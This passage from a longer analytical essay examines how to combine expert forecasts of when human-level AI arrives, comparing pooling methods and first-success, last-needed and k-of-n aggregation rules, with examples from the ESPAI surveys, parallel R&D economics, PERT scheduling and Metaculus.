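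Adamczewski also changed how each respondent's curve was fitted. The earlier analyses used gamma distributions, as the 2019 survey did. These have only two parameters, so they generally can't pass through three given points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that match all three points exactly, which fixed some very poor fits but barely changed the pooled result. Finally, he showed the spread of individual forecasts around the pooled curve.

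| Pooled curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI alone, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL comes from his table. The survey paper has 2116.)

These numbers are enough to separate the effect of merging from the effect of the median. Adamczewski notes that applying his settings to each question separately gave 50% years very close to the published ones, so the move from 2047 to 2073 is almost entirely due to merging. The median brought the 20% and 80% years closer together, and the better fits can explain little of that. Merging the two questions by averaging the top two curves would give 65% in 2110, the midpoint of 80% and 50%, so the averaged curve would reach 80% after 2110. Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier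 than either question on its own. The averaged curve would also be at least 25% in 2047, so it would pass 20% before then, whereas his passes 20% in 2048.

He rated his confidence in the changes as "very high" for showing the spread of opinion, "high" for the better-fitting curves, "moderate" for merging the questions and "very low" for using the median. He called the mean of probabilities a reasonable option and said he chose the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions. That property is convenient for the analyst, but it isn't evidence that the resulting forecast is more accurate.

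A post sharing his report on the forum LessWrong was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is partly fair, given how rarely people had quoted the FAOL result, but taking the median did not reveal the later date. Adamczewski asked readers not to reduce the survey to a 50% year. He preferred that they quote the 20% and 80% years together, ideally with the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation at 1% to 60% by 2048, and at 25% to 100% by 2103.

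Some of that range comes from how the question was asked rather than from disagreement between people. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of only 30%. The survey team assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should hold much the same views on average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Pooling can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but adding respondents won't remove any bias shared by everyone who sees the same version of the question.

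### Which pool forecasts better

The median has some theoretical support. Experts are calibrated if, for example, the things they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. The mean of calibrated experts' probabilities is generally too wide, because it adds the disagreement between experts to each expert's own uncertainty, even though together they know more than any one of them. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the mean of years has the same expected date as the mean of probabilities but always a smaller variance. Hora and colleagues found that, for calibrated experts, the median is also too wide, but less so than the mean of probabilities.

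Real experts are often overconfident, and a wider combined distribution can help correct for this. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Averaging the forecast values at each probability, which is the equivalent of averaging years, did better than averaging probabilities, both when the mean of probabilities was too wide and when it was too narrow. Taylor and Meng review work by Roger Cooke and several co-authors, who compared the two methods on expert judgements from many other fields. They found the mean of probabilities noticeably more accurate and warn that averaging values understates the uncertainty. Studies of electricity prices have produced conflicting results. Taylor and Meng conclude that the choice should depend on past performance in the specific application. The organisers of the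 American forecasting hub for Covid deaths could choose this way because they saw new results every week. They began with a mean of the forecast values at each probability, switched to the median in July 2020 and moved to a weighted mean in November 2021.

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI before it arrives, so shorter-term forecasts about AI are the nearest substitute. These have mostly revealed errors that the experts shared. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts to forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had found similar underestimates in earlier work. When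 most of a panel errs in the same direction, the median will be wrong in that direction too. The mean gives more weight to members who expected faster progress, but one benchmark is weak evidence for preferring it.

The alternative is to give more weight to the better forecasters, if anyone can identify them. How soon people expect human-level AI seems to be of little help in doing so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that survey respondents who expected it by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

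Neither theory nor the track record settles whether to use the mean of probabilities or the median for AI forecasts. The two tend to agree on the 50% year, so the choice often hardly matters there, but it does matter at the ends of the curve. For ESPAI, I would be wary of the extra confidence that comes from using the median, because forecasts that change this much with the wording of a question are probably less certain than they look.

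### Pool first, then combine subfields

An analyst with forecasts from several experts per subfield can combine them in two stages. The first pools the experts within each subfield into one curve, and the second applies an aggregation rule to the subfields' curves. The choice of pooling method doesn't determine the choice of aggregation rule. For example, an analyst can pool the language researchers by taking their median without having to use the median subfield's date as the date for AI.

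Taking one median over all respondents skips stage one and weights the subfields by how many people answered. Suppose 60 language researchers give dates close to 2040, 30 vision researchers give dates close to 2060, and 10 specialists in grasping give dates close to 2110. The median of all 100 answers is near 2040. If the sample came from a robotics conference instead, with 60 grasping specialists and 10 language researchers, the median would be near 2110. Stage one gives medians near 2040, 2060 and 2110 for both samples. Stage two can then use the earliest, middle or latest of these dates, depending on what AI needs.

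The mix of respondents matters less when everyone forecasts the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that reported forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) separately for roboticists and AI experts. The median year given for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, so combining the groups would have changed the result little.

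Stage one requires the experts to forecast the same quantity and the analyst to know which quantity it is. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a member who is 51% sure the share will be 30% and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%. No pooling rule could therefore have recovered the missing probabilities from the answers. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

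Many surveys have too few answers per subfield for combining them to help much. Hanson's list has a single answer for most subfields, and the 2016 ESPAI had two or three per area on average. The median of two answers offers no protection against a bad one. The 2023 survey covered 39 specific tasks, and the survey team gave each respondent four of them, so every task received around 250 estimates, even in less popular research areas. However, this meant that many respondents were forecasting outside their own specialty, without the detailed knowledge that Hanson wanted.

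A large sample makes the pooled curve more stable, but the experts may still disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a LEAP question about whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

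Stage one should pass on the whole curve, since a list of 50% years leaves out much of what the experts know. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) shows how large this loss can be for quantities with a fixed range. It looks for the rule with the smallest possible worst-case error, compared with someone who has all the experts' information. If n experts report only their medians, the best rule gives the average report a weight of 1/n and puts the rest on the midpoint of the range. With 100 experts, their reports would together count for 1%. This is a good reason to ask experts for more than a median, but the rule shouldn't be used to combine arrival dates, because they have no upper limit and because the result guards against the least favourable case and assumes that each extra expert adds no more information than the ones before.

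The ends of the curves matter most when stage two looks for the earliest or latest subfield, because the earliest of many arrival dates depends heavily on small chances of early success, and the latest on small chances of long delay. The median trims these ends. An analyst who plans to use either rule should also run stage one with the mean of probabilities and see how far the final date moves.

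## When subfields are rival approaches

If the subfields are rival approaches, AI as a whole arrives as soon as one of them works. The aggregation rule for this case, the first-success rule, therefore uses the date of the earliest success. That date is usually much earlier than the median, and the rule is easy to misapply.

### The first-success rule

Pooling gives the analyst a curve for each approach. Fᵢ(t) is the chance that approach i has succeeded by year t, so 1 − Fᵢ(t) is the chance that it hasn't. If the approaches are independent, multiplying these second chances together gives the chance that none has succeeded. In every other case AI has arrived:

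P(arrival by t) = 1 − [1 − F₁(t)] × … × [1 − Fₙ(t)]

If two approaches have independent chances of 20% and 10% of succeeding by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, which double-counts the 2% of cases in which both succeed.

The effect is much larger with more approaches. For example, ten independent subfields might each have a lognormal arrival time, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If each has a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logs, each has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 13 and 67 years from now.

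Each subfield has only a 6.7% chance of arriving within nine years. The chance that all ten are still missing then is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so the median time to the first arrival is about nine years. The chance that at least one subfield has arrived is 10% within five years, 90% within sixteen, and 99.9% within thirty. If one success is enough, AI will almost certainly have been around for years by the median subfield's date.

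Picking the earliest of the ten 50% dates would not fix this, because all ten are 30 years. The nine-year figure comes from the early ends of the curves, where each subfield has a small chance of an early success and the small chances add up. It also depends on how many subfields there are:

| Independent approaches | Median first arrival |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 years |
| 2 | 19 years |
| 5 | 12 years |
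| 10 | 9 years |
| 20 | 7 years |
| 100 | 4 years |

An analyst can therefore move the forecast for AI earlier just by dividing the field more finely. Listing two kinds of neural network as separate approaches adds hardly any new chance of success, since the two will mostly succeed or fail together. The width of the curves matters about as much. With ten approaches, the median time to the first arrival is about 16 years if the standard deviation is 0.4 and about five years if it is 1.2.

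Under the first-success rule, "success" has to mean that an approach produces AI as a whole. Hanson asked only about each subfield's own progress, so applying the rule to his answers gives the absurd result that AI had arrived by 1993, because constraint satisfaction had passed human level by then.

### Parallel research and multiple paths

Economists worked out this arithmetic for weapons research long before anyone applied it to AI. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run at once. He found the case for running them in parallel clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

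Nelson published a fuller version in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's main example, the development of a fighter aircraft. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 36%, so the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, to $88 million, because avoiding poor designs saves more than the second prototype costs.

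A third prototype cuts the expected time to about 46 months, but even a good design takes 40, so adding more prototypes saves little further time. In general, if each of N approaches fails with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − qᴺ, which is the first-success rule for approaches with equal chances.

Scherer also points out that this kind of analysis assumes successful approaches are near-perfect substitutes, so that a second success adds nothing. He also criticises Nelson for comparing only efforts that run side by side. If the Air Force builds one prototype at a time, for up to three rounds, and moves on whenever a design is poor, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Similarly, ten approaches to AI give ten simultaneous chances only if people are working on all ten. If most researchers wait to see whether the favourite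 fails, the other nine curves should start later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about minds that greatly exceed human abilities in virtually every domain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide to the book, lists his routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Having several routes makes it more likely that one will work. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom adds that we don't know which route will reach superintelligence first.

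The formula supports him if the extra path doesn't take resources from the others. The path multiplies the chance of no arrival by 1 − F, which can't exceed one, so it can't make arrival less likely. But the gain may be small. If the existing paths give a 50% chance by some date, an independent path with a 5% chance raises the total to 52.5%. Hanson's own book implicitly uses the first-success rule between approaches, because it treats brain emulation and programmed AI as rivals in a race, and uses the median only within programmed AI.

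Experts also disagree about which approaches are promising. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. According to the reading group's summary, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

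### Why the earliest forecast is often too early

In the ten-subfield example, the arrival dates differ. Suppose instead that all ten subfields will reach human level in 30 years, and that one expert on each forecasts the date with an error of 0.8 in logs. The forecasts will look just like the arrival dates in the example. The earliest will typically be about nine years away, which is 21 years too early. The smallest of ten scattered numbers is low whatever the cause of the scatter. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

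The spread in a real survey will reflect both true differences between subfields and experts' errors. If the two contribute equally, each has a standard deviation of about 0.57, since the squares have to add up to 0.64. The earliest of the ten forecasts is still typically nine years. But half of the variance is error, so the best estimate for that subfield is about 16 years, halfway between 9 and 30 on a logarithmic scale. The median time to the first arrival is slightly shorter, at about 13 years, because another subfield may arrive before the apparent leader.

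Hanson's table gives a rough idea of how large the errors can be. The two answers on language, from Cardie and Kautz, convert to 80 and 180 years, a gap of 0.81 in logs. If both were judging the same thing, their answers imply an error of about 0.57 each, which happens to match the error in the mixed example. One pair of answers is very little evidence. Still, a careless use of the first-success rule would select the 80-year figure.

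The remedy is to pool more experts within each approach before taking the earliest date. Averaging the forecasts of nine independent experts on a logarithmic scale cuts an error of 0.57 to about 0.19, and most of the remaining spread then reflects real differences between approaches. Averaging doesn't remove errors the experts share, however. If the specialists in a fashionable approach are all too optimistic about it, the first-success rule will tend to pick that approach and give a date that is too early.

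### Dead ends

Some approaches will never produce human-level AI. The formula allows for this, because an approach's curve can level off below 100%. Suppose each of the ten approaches has some independent chance of being a dead end, and otherwise has the same arrival time as before.

| Chance that each approach is a dead end | Median first arrival | Chance that none ever succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
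| 0% | 9 years | 0% |
| 50% | 12 years | 0.1% |
| 80% | 21 years | 11% |
| 90% | 43 years | 35% |

The first-success forecast remains reliable until dead ends are very common, but the median fails once more than half of the approaches are dead ends. The middle approach then never succeeds, so the median forecast is "never", even if another approach succeeds next year.

Surveys of fractional progress are poor at identifying dead ends. An expert who says an approach has covered 5% of the distance assumes it can eventually cover the other 95%. If it can't, the percentage has no clear meaning, but the conversion still turns it into a forecast of 380 more years. People who have spent twenty years on an approach may also be less likely than others to call it hopeless.

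### Approaches that need each other

Treating approaches as rivals can also be a mistake, because the solution may combine several of them. Neuro-symbolic AI, for example, joins neural networks, which learn patterns from data, to symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. If they are right, the first approach to succeed will combine neural and symbolic methods.

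A combination is ready only when its slower part is. If the ten subfields in the example form five pairs, and AI needs both members of any one pair, the median first arrival moves from about 9 years to between 22 and 23. This excludes any time needed to make the two parts work together. But combinations also add candidates, since ten approaches can form 45 pairs. An analyst who lists only pure approaches may therefore be too optimistic about each one and also miss the combination that works.

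Rival approaches have succeeded in combination before. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its actions, with traditional tree search. Scherer describes how the United States backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb as alternatives during the Second World War, but made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by using two of them together.

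*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) makes a similar claim about ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. It concludes that the best systems combine learned representations, explicit composition of simple steps, and efficient search, and that neither scale nor new mechanisms seem to be enough alone. The survey dates from March 2026, when leading models did very badly on the newest version of the test. Their scores have risen steeply since, so those early results are no longer good evidence that large models need something added.

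### How approaches have displaced one another

The best-known case for displacement is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He describes a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed more computation, and won. Statistical methods then gradually took over language processing. Deep learning, which uses larger neural networks and even less built-in knowledge, later displaced much of this older work.

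Vision followed a similar course. Early researchers looked for edges, generalised cylinders and other hand-designed features, and Sutton writes that neural networks have replaced all of this. Klinger and colleagues also credit deep learning with rapid advances in translation. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) analyses over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It finds that research on neural translation, now an established area, has gradually stabilised, while work on agents and on reasoning across text and images has grown.

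So one approach took over several task categories within a few years, and progress didn't depend on the older methods catching up. This is strong evidence that the median approach can be a poor guide, but weaker evidence that the current leader will produce human-level AI. Hidden Markov models beat their rivals in speech and later lost to deep learning, so an approach can displace all the others without leading to human-level AI.

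Sutton also chose his examples to support a thesis. He doesn't count the general, computation-heavy methods that failed, so we can't learn from the essay how often such methods win. The two methods he recommends, search and learning, worked together in Go. That supports his point about computing power, but it also makes Go an example of approaches that depended on each other.

Some researchers still have hopes for evolutionary methods, which include genetic algorithms, McCluskey's example of an obsolete approach in *AGI Timelines*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about evolutionary methods in a survey for a report on the future of the field. Of the 31% of respondents who chose to answer questions on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world), 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to it (AAAI,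 2025). This group is probably more favorable to the idea than the field as a whole.

Neural networks once looked unpromising. Klinger and colleagues note that many of the key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips developed for video games. They quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who said that backpropagation, the method for training these networks, was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". Someone in the 1990s who extrapolated the progress of neural networks at a steady pace would have predicted that they would succeed much later than they did. The first-success rule relies on the chances of early success, which are hard to judge if an approach can do little for decades and then take over the field.

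### What the narrowing of research can tell us

We can also look for displacement by comparing how much research is done on each approach. Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers in a large preprint archive up to August 2020. They measured diversity by how evenly the research was spread over topics, how far apart the topics were, and a combination of the two, and concluded that it had stagnated. Topics linked to vision and language grew quickly, while the share of topics linked mostly to symbolic methods fell. Companies' research was less diverse and more influential than universities' research.

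A falling share does not mean that researchers abandoned symbolic methods. Some 60% of the AI papers in the archive dated from after 2018, so the number of papers on an approach could grow each year while its share fell. More recent evidence, which covers all of computer science, points to further narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of scientific papers and finds that topic diversity fell almost linearly in computer science but stayed flat in physics and mathematics.

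Narrowing also doesn't prove that the losing approaches were worse. Klinger and colleagues describe how an early lead can lock a technology in. Success attracts money for better data, hardware and software, which make the leading approach even more attractive. They cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from continued work on an alternative. If AI research works like this, some approaches that look obsolete may only lack funding.

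Concentrating work on fewer approaches affects the forecast in two opposite ways. If work continues on only two of the ten approaches in the example, the median first arrival moves from 9 years to 19. But those two receive the money and talent that the other eight would have had, so they should arrive sooner. We can't tell from the number of papers which effect is larger. That depends mostly on whether the favoured approaches can reach human level at all.

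### Whether current methods are enough

Many researchers doubt that they can. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not just the language models in the article's title. Over 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Francesca Rossi, who gave Hanson his estimate for constraint reasoning, led the panel behind the survey.

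The 76% is a share of respondents, so it would be a mistake to enter it in the formula as a 76% chance that current methods are a dead end. The sample was also mostly academic, with 67% of the 475 respondents working in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

Researchers' views seem to vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI could automate AI research. Most researchers at the leading AI companies saw a clear path to this through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in the approach their employers have invested in.

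The doubters don't agree on what is missing either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that some expect targeted improvements to be enough, such as better architectures or a closer link between neural networks and symbolic reasoning, while others think AI needs a fundamental breakthrough that current systems can't help to produce. If the first group is right, neural networks are one part of a combination, and the date depends on when the other parts are ready. If the second group is right, neural networks may be a dead end, and the forecast depends on rival approaches that get little attention today or don't yet exist. If a survey covers only whether scaling will suffice, its results don't show which view a doubter holds, even though the two views call for different calculations.

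### Fixing the list in advance

The first-success rule needs a list of approaches, and Hanson and McCluskey disagreed about how to choose them. Hanson fixed the list in advance to avoid selection bias, but McCluskey thought this kept many dead ends and ignored what researchers had learned since.

Hanson's worry is more serious under the first-success rule than under the median. Adding one overly optimistic entry to a list of fifteen barely moves the median, but it can determine the forecast under the first-success rule. A researcher who defines an approach by the problems it has already solved will conclude that it is nearly finished, and applying the rule will then produce a forecast that AI is about to arrive.

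McCluskey's dead ends matter much less. An approach that can't succeed has F = 0 at every date, so it only multiplies the product in the formula by one. If five approaches can succeed and five are dead ends, the median time to the first arrival is about 12 years whether or not the list includes the dead ends. But dead ends distort the median of the forecasts, which gives each of them as much weight as a viable approach. His complaint is therefore a good reason to stop using the median for rival approaches, but a weaker reason to stop fixing the list.

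Leaving a live approach off the list can make the forecast for the first arrival too late. For example, adding a sixth live approach with a median of 10 years to the five others would bring the first arrival forward from 12 years to just under eight. Forecasters should therefore add new approaches to a fixed list, even if some turn out to be fads.

Hanson's list shows that omissions can have a simpler cause. It has no entry for neural networks, which were displacing many of the other approaches while he collected his answers, because he recorded no answer from anyone representing them. His rule did not exclude neural networks, since they were already a field in 1992.

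Removing old approaches is riskier than adding new ones. During the decades when backpropagation accomplished little, a forecaster relying on the best opinion of the time could easily have crossed neural networks off the list. Scherer mentions a similar mistake in the atomic bomb project. In December 1941, centrifuges were among the most promising ways to separate uranium, but they proved intractable and the government cancelled the production plant within a year. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Deleting a doubtful approach sets its chance of success to zero, whereas keeping it on the list with a low chance does the forecast almost no harm.

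The two positions are compatible if the analyst uses separate lists for separate purposes. Hanson's fixed list is better for learning how often approaches succeed and how fast they advance, because it includes the failures. To forecast what happens next, the analyst needs a list of the approaches that exist now, with their chances of success based on the fixed list's record. An analyst who takes both the candidates and their rates of progress from today's successes will expect the next winner too soon.

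## When subfields are tasks that AI must all master

When the subfields are task categories and AI must master all of them, AI as a whole arrives when it masters the last one. The aggregation rule for this case, the last-needed rule, therefore takes the latest subfield date. It gives later dates than the median, often by decades.

### The last-needed rule

Fᵢ(t) is again the chance that subfield i has reached human level by year t. If the subfields are independent, the chance that all of them have done so is the product of the separate chances:

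P(all by t) = F₁(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

If vision has an 80% chance by 2040 and translation has a 60% chance, an AI that needs both has a 48% chance.

The ten subfields from the first-success example each had a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logs. After 30 years, each has a 50% chance of having arrived, so the chance that all ten have arrived is one in 1,024. That chance reaches 10% after 58 years, 50% after 99 years and 90% after 190 years. At 99 years, each subfield has a 93.3% chance of having arrived, and 0.933 to the tenth power is about 50%.

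| Independent subfields, all needed | Median date for the whole set |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 years |
| 2 | 46 years |
| 5 | 74 years |
| 10 | 99 years |
| 20 | 129 years |
| 100 | 215 years |

As with rival approaches, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the field, but here finer divisions make the forecast too late rather than too early. For example, splitting robotics into grasping, walking and assembly pushes back the date for AI, although nothing about robotics has changed. The formula treats the three tasks as separate chances of delay, when one advance in robotics would probably help with all of them.

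Errors in the forecasts also tend to make the latest one too late. Suppose half of the variance among the ten forecasts comes from experts' mistakes and half from real differences between subfields. The latest forecast will still typically be about 99 years away, but AI will typically master the last subfield after about 70 years. An analyst who uses the latest forecast will therefore tend to predict too late a date, just as using the earliest forecast gives too early a date under the first-success rule.

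The list of subfields needs more care here than it does for rival approaches, because wrongly listing a hopeless task as necessary makes the product zero forever, while including a hopeless approach doesn't affect a first-success forecast. In Hanson's table, the slowest subfield is human-understandable explanation, at 3,980 years or more. Highly skilled people often can't explain how they do what they do, so it isn't obvious that human-level AI needs this ability. Without it, the longest wait in the table falls to 1,980 years or more, for grasping and computer-assisted training.

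### When part of the list is enough

Hanson himself thought that AI would need most subfields, not all of them. The k-of-n rule covers this case: AI arrives when any k of the n subfields have. If the subfields are independent and share the same curve F, the number that have arrived by year t follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least k is

P(at least k of n by t) = Σ C(n, j) × F(t)ʲ × [1 − F(t)]ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

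C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j subfields from n. Suppose AI needs any eight of the ten subfields in the example. After 50 years, each has about a 74% chance of having arrived. The chance that exactly eight have arrived is 27%, exactly nine 17%, and all ten 5%, so the chance that at least eight have arrived is about 49%. The median arrival time for this AI is therefore just over 50 years.

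| Subfields needed, out of ten | Median date for AI |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 years |
| 3 | 18 years |
| 5 | 27 years |
| 6 | 33 years |
| 8 | 50 years |
| 9 | 66 years |
| 10 | 99 years |

Setting k to 1 gives the first-success rule, and setting it to 10 gives the last-needed rule. The median subfield's date of 30 years falls between the fifth and sixth arrivals, so it is right only if mastering about half of the subfields is enough. Beyond that point, each additional required subfield adds more years than the one before. Requiring a sixth adds six years, and requiring a tenth adds 33.

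Real subfields have different curves, so the binomial formula does not apply. The analyst can instead run a simulation that draws an arrival date for each subfield from its own curve, sorts the dates, and records the kth. After several thousand repetitions, the recorded dates form the curve for AI as a whole.

"Any eight" is also a generous assumption, because some tasks may be essential and others optional. Suppose an AI needs seven of the ten subfields. If any seven will do, the median is 40 years. If three particular subfields are essential and the AI needs any four of the other seven, the median is 59 years. The second median is longer because progress in other subfields can't make up for an essential one that falls behind.

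A small change in k can matter even more in real data. Hanson's table has about seven subfields that look like task categories. On a straight-line extrapolation, language would take between 80 and 180 years, and analogical reasoning, early vision and robotics would take 380 each. Grasping and computer-assisted training would take at least 1,980, and explanation at least 3,980. An AI that needs four of the seven would arrive after 380 years, which is also the median, but one that needs five would take at least 1,980. Both four and five count as "most" of seven, so Hanson's premise allows arrival times that differ by at least a factor of five.

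### A limit that holds under any correlation

Independence is a strong assumption, but part of the result doesn't need it. Suppose that of all the required subfields, vision has the latest 50% date, 2060. An AI that has mastered every task has mastered vision, so the chance of "everything" by a given year can't be higher than the chance of vision by that year. Before 2060 the chance of vision is below 50%, and the chance of everything must be below 50% too. The 50% date for everything therefore can't be earlier than 2060. In general,

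P(all by t) ≤ the smallest of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)

and so the median date for "all" is never earlier than the latest of the separate medians. The argument makes no use of how the subfields are related. It works for other percentages as well: the 10% date for everything can't come before the latest of the separate 10% dates.

There is a limit on the other side too. The chance that at least one subfield is missing can't exceed the sum of the chances that each is missing, so

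P(all by t) ≥ 1 − {[1 − F₁(t)] + … + [1 − Fₙ(t)]}

In the ten-subfield example, the median time until AI masters the whole set is between 30 and 112 years. It is 30 years only if AI masters all ten subfields at the same time. If the subfields are independent, the median is 99 years, close to the late end of the range.

The first inequality still holds after pooling. If every expert gives "all tasks" a probability no higher than they give any single task, the mean and median of their probabilities have the same property. This makes the inequality a useful check on surveys. If a survey's forecast for the whole is earlier than its forecast for one of the parts, either the experts contradict themselves, the difference comes from sampling error, or the part doesn't belong to the whole.

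### Merge bias in project schedules

Project planners met the same problem with PERT, a scheduling method the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile programme. A planner estimates how long each activity will take, adds up the expected times along each chain of activities, and uses the largest total as the expected length of the project. This calculation leaves out the chance that another chain will overrun and finish last.

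Suppose ten teams work in parallel, and final assembly can start only when all of them have finished. Each team's time follows a bell curve with a mean of ten weeks and a standard deviation of two. PERT gives ten weeks for this stage, which is too short even if every team's estimate is unbiased, because the slowest team takes about 13 weeks on average. The chance that all ten finish within ten weeks is one in 1,024. Even with only two teams, the slower one takes a little over 11 weeks on average.

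Planners call this merge bias because it arises where parallel chains merge. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Charles Ryavec analysed it, along with other errors in the method, in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). The bias exists because early and late finishes don't cancel out at a merge. A team that finishes two weeks early waits for the others, but one that finishes two weeks late holds everyone up.

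The bias is largest when the chains are about equally long. If one team needs thirty weeks and the other nine need ten, the project takes about thirty weeks, and the other nine hardly affect the total. Likewise, if nine of the ten subfields keep their median of 30 years but the tenth has a median of 300, the median time to master all ten is about 305 years. A forecaster should then focus on the tenth subfield, since better forecasts for the other nine would change the result very little.

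### Definitions of AI that use the rule

Some forecasting questions have the last-needed rule built in. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and each defines it by four tests that a single system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system must convince judges in a Turing test that it is human and answer at least 90% of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

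The question about the "first general AI system" has harder tests: passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assembling a complicated model car from instructions, answering exam questions in dozens of academic subjects, and solving programming problems like those set in job interviews. The last-needed rule also applies within the exam test, because the system must score at least 75% in every subject and average 90% overall.

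In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed median dates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. If the four tests for weakly general AI were independent and equally hard, a 50% chance of passing them all by August 2028 would require an 84% chance of passing each. However correlated the tests are, someone who gives AI only a 40% chance of passing the model car test by October 2032 can't consistently accept a 50% chance of general AI by then.

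Metaculus's condition is stricter than the last-needed rule in that a single system must pass all four tests. If four different programs have each passed one test, the question stays open, so the date can be later than when AI passes the last individual test. ESPAI's definition of HLMI doesn't require a single system. It refers to "unaided machines" in the plural, which could be a different machine for each task.

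On the other hand, HLMI covers every task that human workers do, while the Metaculus question names only a few. That alone would lead one to expect later dates for HLMI, and they have been later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 with a Metaculus median of 2039 in the same year, which had dropped to 2031 by 2025. But ESPAI surveyed researchers and Metaculus draws on volunteers, so the number of tasks is only one possible reason for the gap.

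### Testing the 2023 survey against itself

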